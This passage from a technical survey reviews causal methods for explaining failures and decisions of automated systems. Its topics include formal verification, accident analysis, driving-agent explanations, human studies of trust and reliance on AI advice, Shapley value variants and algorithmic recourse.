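A failure can have several equally valid explanations. In the scene with six numbered obstacles, the manufacturer's investigator could report that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause the crash, and the injured person's investigator could report the same of obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Both would be right, but a reader of either report would not learn that there was another explanation. Investigators should therefore list all the explanations they find, which requires a search that continues past the first one.

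Whether something was a cause can depend on what counts as the same failure. On the icy road described earlier, the car hit the truck at 17 metres per second, and with timely detection it would have hit it at 13. Late detection was therefore a cause if the failure is defined as hitting the truck at more than 15 metres per second, but not if it is defined as hitting the truck at any speed. Elimelech and colleagues leave this definition to the user, which is reasonable, but the two sides in a lawsuit would choose different ones.

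### Counterexamples in formal verification

Computer scientists used actual causes to explain failures well before anyone applied them to driving. A model checker is a program that checks whether every possible execution of a system's mathematical model obeys a given rule. If one doesn't, the program returns that execution as a counterexample. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) points out that counterexamples can be so long and complex that engineers need another tool to find what went wrong.

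In 2012 Ilan Beer, Hana Chockler and colleagues used Halpern and Pearl's definition of causality to find the causes of a single failure. Suppose a brake controller must brake within three steps of an obstacle signal, and the model checker returns a counterexample with 20 signals over 200 steps, or 4,000 values. The obstacle signal comes on once, at step 147, and the brake is off at steps 148, 149 and 150. Changing any one of those four values would satisfy the rule, so they are the causes, and the engineer can ignore the other 3,996. This explains why the execution broke the rule, but the engineer still has to examine the controller's design to find out why it didn't brake.

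Later work takes more of the system into account. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) builds on a method that looks for causes in all the executions that break a rule, not just one. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) compares the failed execution with similar ones, using a measure of distance between executions. An event is a cause if the most similar executions without it avoid the failure. Yaacov and colleagues similarly look for the smallest change to the obstacles, and both methods require choosing how to measure distance. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) turns Halpern and Pearl's conditions into a logical formula, so existing solvers can search for causes in models or in a machine's logged data.

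These methods let an engineer with a complete model reason about every possible execution, including those no test has tried. But engineers usually have no such model of a car's neural controller together with the road. Simulation needs only the ability to run the car, but it can miss anything the runs didn't include.

### Why-Because Analysis

Accident investigators have to explain events that they cannot fully model or rerun. Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin developed for this purpose, starts from official reports and other records. Investigators work backwards from the accident, asking at each step what was needed for the event to happen, and apply the but-for test to each proposed link. This produces a graph of causal factors that ends in the accident.

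Ibrahim and colleagues converted one of these graphs into a causal model. The graph covers the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, which killed everyone on board a Tupolev Tu-154M and a Boeing 757. The air traffic controller had an exceptionally heavy workload, maintenance had disrupted communications at the control centre, and the Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and the on-board collision-avoidance system. The graph has 95 factors, including 31 starting points whose causes it doesn't show.

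The software found a minimal cause of 14 events, most of them reasons why the controller intervened too late. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this agrees with the immediate cause in the official German report. But they had to decide by hand, for each event in the graph, whether its causes were all needed or were alternatives. They also added preemption by hand, deciding, for instance, that the controller's failure preempted the failure of the collision-avoidance system, and that the heavy workload preempted the aircraft's crossing routes, because people tend to blame exceptional events.

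Much of the answer therefore came from these decisions. Once the workload preempts the crossing routes, the routes are unlikely to appear as a cause, even if they were necessary for the collision. The size of the cause also depends on what the researchers treated as alternatives. If every link had to pass the but-for test, as in the original method, changing any one of the factors would have prevented the collision, but a minimal cause with 14 events implies that changing fewer than 14 would not have prevented it. The agreement with the official report is only weak evidence that the software found the right cause, because the researchers made their decisions after the report came out.

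Even so, a Why-Because graph can include factors that the obstacle studies cannot, such as a disrupted phone system, a tired operator or a warning chime that someone removed. An investigator of a Tesla crash could draw such a graph first and then use a simulator to test the links that concern the car, such as whether an alert two seconds earlier would have left room to stop. The simulator can also test whether the driver would have reacted to that alert, but only if someone has already studied how drivers respond.

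## Explaining an agent's choice to the people who rely on it

Most people who use an automated system wonder about its ordinary choices but never have to investigate a crash. A passenger may want to know why the car changed lanes, or a warehouse worker why a robot dropped a box. They usually want a one-sentence answer right away.

Researchers have tested several easily confused effects of such explanations. An explanation may increase people's trust, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines as psychological confidence in a system. It may also improve their understanding, which researchers often test by asking people to predict what the system will do next. Safety depends most on correct reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A persuasive explanation of a bad decision can increase trust and make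 reliance worse.

### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains the choices of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its main example is an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and try to destroy their opponents'.

A person first draws a causal graph of the game, with variables such as the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks, soldiers and destroyed enemy units, and labels each arrow with an action. For instance, supply depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only when the agent trains soldiers. While the agent learns to play, the software records what follows each action and fits an equation to each of these effects. The graph and its equations make up an action influence model.

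To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the software follows the arrows from that action to the rewards at the end of the chain. It reports only the start and end, because a long chain could overwhelm the user. The answer is that the agent's immediate goal is to have more supply depots, and its ultimate goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

If the user asks "Why not build barracks?", the software works out the conditions in which barracks would have been the best choice and compares them with the actual ones. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot but would have three in those conditions. Nothing else differs, so the explanation mentions only supply depots. The sentence the user reads omits both numbers, although "I have one and need three" would arguably be more helpful.

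The equations describe how actions affect the game, not how the agent's neural network chooses an action, so the explanation is faithful only if the agent chooses the action the model ranks best. Madumal and colleagues checked this by using the model to predict the agent's next action. A wrong prediction means the explanation can't reflect how the agent chose. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 68% to 84% in four simpler tasks, and 57% for a simulated walking robot.

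The team also tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. Participants watched clips of the game and could ask "why" and "why not" questions, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. Those given causal explanations averaged 5.5 correct predictions, compared with 4.2 for those given no explanations and 4.5 for those given simpler, non-causal ones. Both differences were statistically significant. More detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than no explanations.

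Trust did not change significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player, in which case more trust would have been a bad result. The study measured understanding and trust, but participants did not have to decide whether to rely on the agent.

### Explaining a lane change without a fixed graph

Drawing one causal graph for a busy road would be hard because the vehicles that matter change from second to second. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called CEMA, which requires only a program that can simulate how the traffic might develop, not a causal graph.

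In the first scenario, another car cuts in front of an automated car and slows to turn right. The automated car plans to move to the left lane, and a passenger who sees this plan on a display asks why.

CEMA identifies the purpose of the lane change separately from the events that led to it. To find the purpose, it simulates 100 possible futures starting just before the lane change. In each one, it randomly samples every other vehicle's destination and path from the car's predictions, and the car's planning software determines what the car does. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the car changes lanes in 70 of these futures and reaches its destination in 14 seconds on average, while in the other 30 it stays in its lane and takes 20 seconds. If collisions and acceleration hardly differ between the two groups, the time saved is the largest difference, and CEMA gives the explanation "It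 will decrease the time to goal."

To find the events that led to the lane change, CEMA goes back further, to the start of the car's previous action, so that vehicle 1 has a chance to behave differently. It then simulates another 100 futures, which might look like this:

| What vehicle 1 does | Futures | Car changes lanes in | Average time if it changes lanes | Average time if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
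| Slows down to turn right | 60 | 54 | 14 s | 20 s |
| Drives straight on | 40 | 6 | 12 s | 12 s |

CEMA describes each future with yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 slows down or a van behind speeds up. It fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a lane change from these features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$$

Each f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and CEMA ranks the features by their weights w. In the table, the odds of a lane change are 54 to 6 if vehicle 1 slows down and 6 to 34 if it doesn't, so this feature gets a large weight. If the van's speed makes no difference to how often the car changes lanes, that feature's weight will be close to zero. A simple language program turns the top features into sentences. When the passenger asks why changing lanes saves time, CEMA replies that vehicle 1 will be slower,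 and then that it will "decelerate and turn right".

This ranking follows a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas. They propose that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which factors correlate with the outcome.

However, factors that go together in simulations, as in driving logs, are not necessarily causes. In the table, the average time is 13.8 seconds when the car changes lanes and 13.2 when it stays, so changing lanes appears to waste time, even though it saves six seconds whenever vehicle 1 slows down and loses no time otherwise. Vehicle 1's braking is a confounder, because it makes the car both slower and more likely to change lanes. Starting the simulations just before the lane change, when vehicle 1 is already braking, reduces this problem but may not remove it, since the planner can still respond to what vehicle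 1 does afterwards.

The feature "vehicle 1 is slower than us" has a different problem, because it could be an effect of the decision it is supposed to explain. CEMA measures it partly after the lane change begins, when the car may be faster because it has changed lanes. A simulator can avoid both errors by running the same future twice, forcing the car to change lanes in one run and stay in its lane in the other.

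### How well CEMA works

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four traffic scenarios and report that it found the same causes as experts. They don't give a percentage, and four scenarios would be too few for a meaningful one. The expert explanations also came from an earlier paper on the car's planning software, written by some of the same researchers.

When the researchers added traffic to the lane-change scenario, for a total of 20 vehicles, CEMA had 180 features to choose from and still ranked the important ones highest. It also succeeded with 16 vehicles in two of the other scenarios. The researchers made sure that the extra traffic didn't change the car's actions, so these tests show that irrelevant vehicles don't disrupt CEMA's rankings, but not how well it works when ten vehicles all influence a decision.

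In a study, 200 participants watched animations of the scenarios and rated explanations from 1 to 5. Some explanations came from CEMA, and the rest were the best of those written by 54 other people. On average, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the human ones. When participants didn't know which explanations came from CEMA, they rated the human ones 0.22 points lower.

Half the participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before seeing explanations, and half afterwards. On a five-point scale, trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. Agreement that self-driving cars are reliable was almost the same in both groups (2.30 and 2.32), while willingness to use them for decisions was a little higher in the second (2.60 compared with 2.42). Everyone in the second group had seen human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the difference may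 not be due to CEMA. The car also behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the study can't show whether CEMA's explanations would increase trust in a bad decision too.

Some of the same researchers have since built a system that uses interventions more directly, described in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025). A language model queries a driving simulator for up to ten rounds. It can remove a vehicle, add one, or simulate a vehicle acting differently. According to DeepSeek-R1's output in the lane-change scenario, the car stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1 didn't cut in and when vehicle 1 was absent. This comparison is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation across sampled futures.

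The team tested this system, AXIS, with five language models on ten scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations for correctness against expert ones. Access to the simulator raised every model's average score, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Claude also had to pick the car's destination from four options. It was right 56% of the time with no explanation and 50% to 73% of the time with explanations from AXIS. Plausible explanations from models that couldn't test them in the simulator were no real help, with Claude right 45% to 59% of the time.

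These results probably overstate AXIS's performance, because it wrote an explanation in each round and the researchers reported the one that scored best for correctness and preference. A passenger's car couldn't choose that way, since it wouldn't have the expert's answer. Judging by the percentages, there were also only 22 questions, so GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% amounts to three more correct answers. Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with people, which matters because a language model's score doesn't establish that an explanation helps a passenger.

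### Learning the causes of a robot's failures

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) have a robot learn a causal model from simulated practice and use it to explain its mistakes. The robot's first task is to put one cube on top of another. They simulated 20,000 attempts, randomizing how far off-centre the robot released the cube, how high above the lower cube it was, and what colour the cubes were. This randomization ruled out confounders. A causal discovery algorithm correctly found that position and height affect success and colour doesn't.

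When a real attempt fails, the software searches for the smallest change that would probably have made it succeed. It divides each variable into ranges and moves one variable at a time to a neighbouring range, then tries combinations of moves, until the predicted probability of success exceeds 80%. In one example, the robot releases the cube 1.5 centimetres off-centre and 5 centimetres up, which has a 58% chance of success. Moving to the next lower range of heights, 3.2 to 4.5 centimetres, raises this to 91%, so the explanation is that the cube was too high. Releasing the cube closer to the centre would also have been enough, so the robot's explanation depends on which variable the search tries first.

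The researchers compared the model with 180 attempts by each of two real robots. The predicted probabilities matched the real ones with an accuracy of 71% for one robot and 69% for the other, and 72% for a second task, dropping a ball into a container. The mismatch affects the explanations because real cubes began to fall off at release heights of about 2 or 3.5 centimetres, lower than in the simulation. A robot that corrected its height as the example suggests might well fail again.

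The causal model for the second task also needed human help. The algorithm found four links between the container's type, height, size and curvature but couldn't determine their direction, so the researchers chose it. Neither task's model includes the robot's sensors and motors, so a technician who learns that the cube was too high would still have to find out why the robot released it there. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro didn't test whether the explanations help anyone do this. A later paper, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), extends the goal from explaining failures to preventing them.

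### What people look for in an explanation

In a 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology, Tim Miller described several habits in how people ask for and give explanations that designers of explanations had mostly ignored. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. "Why did you change lanes?" may mean "rather than stay behind that car" or "rather than wait until after the junction", and each needs a different answer. An event may have hundreds of causes, but people give one or two, often the unusual ones. They also generally find a cause more satisfying than a probability.

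An explanation that selects only a few causes, such as "Vehicle 1 was slowing down", is a good answer for a passenger, but an investigator who has to prevent the next crash also needs to know the causes it leaves out.

People also like explanations that refer to goals. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short animated scenes and 382 others to judge the explanations. The resulting public dataset, HEADD, contains 14 scenarios, more than 1,300 explanations and the judges' ratings. The judges preferred explanations in terms of the car's goals to counterfactual ones, and they rated an explanation more highly the more it seemed to be about goals. People mentioned mental states about as often whether they thought a human or a computer was driving.

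The comparison was somewhat unfair to counterfactuals because the researchers got them by asking people to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, so the writers weren't trying to explain what it did. Giving people the explanations they like is also risky. One of the highest-rated explanations was that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe. Someone could say that about almost any stop at a crossing, including one caused by a faulty sensor.

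Other experiments have found that people like counterfactual explanations. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren and colleagues showed people the decisions of an imaginary app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read counterfactuals, such as that Mary would have been under the limit if she had weighed more. Others read causal explanations that used "because". The counterfactuals led to more satisfaction and trust, but both kinds of explanation helped people equally to predict the app's later decisions.

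*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four more experiments of this kind. They also used an app about chemical safety, which had the same underlying cases with unfamiliar labels. In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactuals as more helpful but again predicted the app's decisions no better with them. They predicted correctly 66% of the time for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

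In the second experiment, 173 people decided what they would do themselves, such as whether they would drive. This time their decisions were more accurate after counterfactual explanations, but only when the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe. In the dangerous cases, "because" explanations worked better. Celar and Byrne point out that in each case the more effective explanation mentioned the bad outcome. For a man who was under the limit, for example, it was the counterfactual explanation that an empty stomach would have put him over it. Designers of warnings might therefore do well to mention the danger, whether they use a counterfactual or a "because" explanation.

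In the last two experiments the app was always wrong. People agreed with it in only 42% to 43% of the alcohol cases, so they apparently used their own knowledge. For chemicals they agreed in 52% to 53% of cases, about what guessing would produce, and rated the app's explanations as more helpful than those for alcohol. This suggests that bad explanations are harder to recognise in an unfamiliar field. The experiments didn't test whether people follow bad advice, because participants couldn't see the app's answer when they made their own decisions.

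The studies with human participants so far therefore provide a lot of evidence about what people like, some about what they understand, and almost none about correct reliance:

| Study | Trust or approval | Understanding | Correct reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues, StarCraft II | No significant change in trust | Better predictions | Not measured |
| Gyevnar and colleagues, CEMA | Slightly more trust | Not measured | Not measured |
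| Gyevnar and colleagues, HEADD | Goals preferred to counterfactuals | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Features of Explainability* | Counterfactuals preferred | No difference between counterfactual and causal | Not measured |
| Celar and Byrne | Counterfactuals preferred if the app was right | No difference between counterfactual and causal | Own decisions, but with no advice on screen |

People's reports of their own understanding are a poor substitute for measurements of it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. Their ratings fell sharply after they tried to write down how the devices work. An explanation of a car's decision could likewise leave a driver feeling they understand the car when they don't.

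### When the advice is wrong

To measure correct reliance, researchers have to give people some bad advice and see whether they follow it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues did this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answers, right or wrong, so they did not improve the joint performance of person and AI.

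Professionals can make the same mistake. In a 2021 study by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They made significantly worse choices when they were given wrong recommendations with short, easily understood explanations.

The evidence is mixed. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Without help, they were 73.0% accurate. A normal AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it highlighted areas of the X-ray as an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The explanations in this study didn't make clinicians easier to mislead, but they also did little to reveal the bias, even though the highlighted areas were sometimes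 irrelevant to the diagnosis.

A 2024 study by Drew Prinster and colleagues shows why average accuracy can hide this problem. They gave 220 doctors advice on chest X-rays with one of two kinds of explanation, either a mark on the suspicious area or a comparison with similar past images. When the advice was right, doctors were 92.8% accurate with marks and 85.3% with comparisons. When it was wrong, they were only 23.6% and 26.1% accurate. If the advice is right with probability q, overall accuracy with marks is

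$$0.928\,q + 0.236\,(1-q)$$

For an AI system that is right 90% of the time, this average is 86% for marks and 79% for comparisons. A hospital that considered only these averages would choose marks, but its doctors would still miss about three-quarters of the system's mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those mistakes do.

People can still rely on wrong advice from more capable AI. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial didn't compare advice with and without explanations.

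Explanations seem to help when they make the advice easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with help from an AI system. When a maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot, people accepted fewer wrong answers. The explanation made little difference when checking it took as much effort as solving the maze.

By that standard, some of CEMA's answers are much more useful than others. A passenger can look out of the window to see whether vehicle 1 is slowing down, but can't easily check that changing lanes will save time. A driver with one second to brake doesn't have time to check an answer, so engineers have to check the answers for that situation in advance.

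Afroogh and colleagues would go further and replace most post-hoc explanations for users with tests in which experts verify a system's output. Such tests can establish how often a system is wrong, which a hospital or car maker needs to know before deployment, but they don't show a doctor or driver whether it is wrong now. A causal explanation might, if it cites something the person can see is false, such as a braking car that isn't there.

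No study described here has tested this idea on the road or in a hospital. The explanations in the medical studies were mostly highlighted areas or brief summaries that weren't based on tested causal claims, and the causal methods haven't been tested on users who are given bad advice. The obvious experiment is to put experienced drivers in a simulator with a car that sometimes changes lanes when it shouldn't, and to count how often they take over when the car is wrong and when it is right, with and without an explanation from a system like CEMA. Both counts are needed because an explanation that makes drivers distrust the car even when it is right would not be an improvement.

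## Causal explanations of trained neural networks

The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides causal methods for explaining trained models into two kinds. Internally causal methods describe how a model's inputs directly affect its output, while externally causal methods describe how things in the world affect the output through the inputs.

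Suppose fog turns a camera image grey, and the network then reports a clear road. An internally causal explanation is that the grey pixels caused the output. An engineer can test this by editing the image. An externally causal explanation is that the fog caused the output. To test this, the engineer also needs to know how fog changes images, including indirectly, as when other drivers switch on their lights.

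Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, show how much an externally causal method requires. Besides the network, they need a causal model of the concepts and a program that turns concepts into images. They use these to explain classifiers of face photographs. If a photograph lacks a concept z and the network didn't make a prediction ŷ, they calculate the probability that adding the concept would have produced the prediction:

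$$P(\hat{y}_{do(z=1)} = 1 \mid z = 0,\ \hat{y} = 0)$$

This is the probability of sufficiency, the counterpart of the probability of necessity used earlier for the foggy crashes.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Many popular explanations of AI systems use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's earnings among its players. For a network, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between this prediction and the average one. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, credits each with the change it makes to the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order. With n inputs in the set N, input i receives

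$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. Researchers disagree about how to calculate v(S), and the two main choices are

$$v_{cond}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{int}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$$

The conditional version averages over past cases that match the known inputs. The interventional version fixes the known inputs and draws the rest from all past cases.

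Suppose a car has two fog sensors, x₁ and x₂, which have always agreed and report fog half the time. The program that slows the car reads only the first, so f = x₁. When both sensors report fog, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the sensors.

| Inputs known | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
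| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, whichever sensor comes first gets the full 0.5, so each averages 0.25. In the interventional version, x₁ gets 0.5 in either order and x₂ gets 0.

The function and its figures come from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which argues that the conditional answer is wrong because the program ignores x₂. The paper distinguishes the real features of an object from the numbers entered into the program. Only the numbers cause the output, and an engineer can change one without changing the others. Intervening on the numbers therefore gives the interventional formula, whatever the causal links between the real features. The designers of SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, had proposed the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues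 argue that the interventional version is the correct one.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends the conditional version. It mainly objects that the interventional version runs the network on combinations of inputs that never occur, so the network was not trained on them and may behave erratically. In an artificial test, a program detected outliers perfectly, and the researchers knew which five of the 20 inputs made each outlier unusual. The interventional version failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. The conditional version made far fewer mistakes.

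They also trained a network to predict people's incomes, then adjusted it to depend less on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values barely changed. A company could use this kind of adjustment to hide discrimination.

A value of zero may reasonably describe how the second network uses that one input, but it is a poor answer to whether the network treats men and women differently. The conditional version reveals the connection but can't show that sex is the cause, because it also gives credit to inputs that are merely correlated with something the network uses, as the fog sensors show.

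In safety work, inputs that look impossible can still matter. The two sensors have always agreed, so the input (1, 0) appears nowhere in the log, but it will appear when one of them breaks. An engineer who wants to know which sensor can fail without affecting the car needs the interventional answer.

### Putting the world back in

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that an explanation should use interventions, but they intervene on the world instead of the program's inputs:

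$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

The credit given to each fog sensor now depends on why their readings agree. If fog causes both readings, forcing x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, so x₂ gets no credit. If the second sensor sends its reading to the first, forcing x₂ to 1 also changes x₁, and each gets 0.25.

Their own example is a program that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature. The season affects the temperature, but the program doesn't use the season directly. The average temperature is 4°C in winter, 15°C in autumn and 10°C over the whole year. Suppose each degree above the yearly average adds 100 rentals. The program then predicts 300 rentals above average for both a winter day and an autumn day at 13°C.

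| Version | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +300 | 0 | +300 |
| Causal | −300 | +600 | +250 | +50 |
| Causal, season always first | −600 | +900 | +500 | −200 |

The interventional version gives the same explanation for a warm winter day and a cool autumn day. Heskes and colleagues find this unnatural because people compare an event with what is normal, and 13°C is unusually warm for winter. Their version also separates an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs.

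The last row of the table uses the idea of revealing known causes before their effects, which comes from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019). That paper combined the idea with the conditional formula, so it needed only a partial order of the inputs, not a full causal graph. Its income example put age, sex, native country and race before inputs such as occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but became the most important input in this order, because it helps to predict many of the others.

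However, attributions can depend too much on the order assigned to the inputs. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated binary inputs is 1. For an output of 1, each input gets an attribution of 0.25. If someone merely declares that the first input comes before the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.5, although neither input affects the other.

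The dispute seems to be more about which question to ask than about mathematics. An engineer who wants to know what a program responds to should use the interventional version and watch for strange behaviour on unrealistic inputs. A claim about how fog or sex affects the output requires a causal model of the world. The conditional version is useful for measuring how informative an input is, but that isn't a causal effect in either sense.

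*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both main versions of Shapley values, the conditional and the interventional. The conditional version requires a further model of how the inputs are related. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to the interventional version. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found a third variant clearest, although it treats every missing input as independent of all the others and so produces even more impossible combinations of inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values name the version, and it seems that a safety case should do at least this.

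### Advice that doesn't work

People often want to know how to get a different output. A counterfactual explanation is usually the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the prediction. Most methods for finding one treat the inputs as independent, which can lead to useless advice. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a team that wants to grow more rice and can choose where to plant it.

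In an example with invented numbers, a program adds a field's altitude in hundreds of metres to its temperature in degrees Celsius, and predicts a good harvest if the total is above 27. A field at 500 metres and 20°C scores 25. The program's explanation is that a field 300 metres higher, at the same temperature, would have scored 28. But air cools by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the higher field would be at 17°C and also score 25. Moving the rice there would not change the prediction.

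Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the suggested inputs is generally guaranteed to work only if those inputs don't affect any others. In other cases, the advice may fail or require a larger change than necessary. Suppose a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds $225,000, and an applicant has an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. With savings fixed, the applicant would need to earn more than $100,000. If the applicant saves 30% of any extra income, an income above $85,000 is enough.

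One method searches over actions instead of inputs. For each action, it uses the three-step counterfactual procedure to work out what else would change, then chooses the least demanding action that alters the prediction. This requires a complete causal model with no hidden common causes, which is rarely available.

Even then, the action changes only the prediction. Paracetamol lowers a fever, so it might lead a program to predict that a patient doesn't have sepsis, but it won't treat the infection. A hospital needs to know what would change the illness, and that requires a causal model of the disease.

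*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) uses a similar loan example to argue that an explanation should also include what people must not change. An applicant's income of $50,000 and initial deposit of $25,000 result in savings of $40,000. The bank says that this income and deposit are enough for a loan, but refuses the loan after the applicant spends $20,000 of the savings. The bank should have said that they were enough provided that nobody touched the savings. Similarly, timely detection may be enough to prevent a crash only if nobody has switched off the automatic brakes.

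Beckers counts a value as an actual cause if it is part of a good sufficient explanation and the alternative value wouldn't have improved that explanation. In one example, a loan applicant has an income of $250,000 and savings of $125,000. The bank would approve this loan whatever the applicant earned, so income fails the but-for test. But an income of $250,000 is enough for approval without any savings, while $200,000 isn't, so earning $250,000 rather than $200,000 counts as a cause. This kind of explanation is useful to an applicant who plans to spend the savings, and would be equally useful to an engineer who wants to know which parts of a car would still keep it safe if a backup failed.

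By contrast, suppose a fire sets off sprinklers, which put it out. The fire and working sprinklers are enough to explain why the building is still standing. Beckers doesn't count the fire as a cause of this, because the absence of a fire would have explained it better, without relying on the sprinklers.

The paper is a conceptual analysis and assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model. It calls methods such as Shapley values purely associational, but Janzing and colleagues regard their version as causal. I think this is mostly a disagreement about which system the word "causal" refers to.

 

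Beckers also proves that these distinctions disappear if no input affects any other.

### The smallest set of pixels

Pixels come close to meeting that condition. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that painting over one part of a photograph doesn't change the rest. Their program, ReX, looks for a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient for the network's classification with all the others masked. Such a set is the same kind of sufficient explanation as the obstacles that reproduced a crash.

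An exact search would take too long, so ReX approximates it. It divides the image at random into four rectangles, masks them in 14 combinations, and checks which masked images the network still classifies the same way. ReX assigns a share of responsibility to the rectangles that matter and divides them further. It repeats the process from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results into a map. Finally, it adds pixels to a masked image in order of responsibility until the network gives the original classification again.

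On four sets of images, ReX's explanations covered an average of 3% to 4% of the image for the networks ResNet50 and ConvNext, and 14% to 22% for the third network tested, ViT. ReX took about six seconds per image. With ResNet50 on the ImageNet photographs, it needed 3.3% of the image, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, which requires access to the network's internals, and 6.5% for LIME, which doesn't. When the researchers added black patches to photographs, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patches.

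People may not recognise a small explanation. On one set of images with human-drawn outlines, 62% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 fell inside the outlined object, slightly less than for Grad-CAM (67%) and LIME (65%). The masked images are also unlike anything in the network's training data, which is the objection Frye and colleagues raised against interventional Shapley values.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to compare 15 classifiers. The average pixel set covered between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on the classifier, and different networks sometimes relied on different parts of the same object. For all 15, the sets were larger on average when the classification was wrong. For one ConvNext model, they covered an average of 12.2% of the image when it was misclassified and 7.5% when it was classified correctly. This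 difference might help engineers find weak spots, but sizes vary so much between images that a large set probably wouldn't reliably indicate that a particular classification is wrong.

More seriously, one image can have several valid explanations. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) found four for a photograph of a starfish, each sufficient on its own. For a photograph of a bus, either the area around the rear tyre or the front tyre with a sliver of the rear one was sufficient. If ReX reports that a truck's brake lights are sufficient for the output "truck", an engineer might conclude that the detector would miss a truck with broken lights, but the wheels might also be sufficient. Chockler and colleagues therefore built a tool that searches for more than one explanation.

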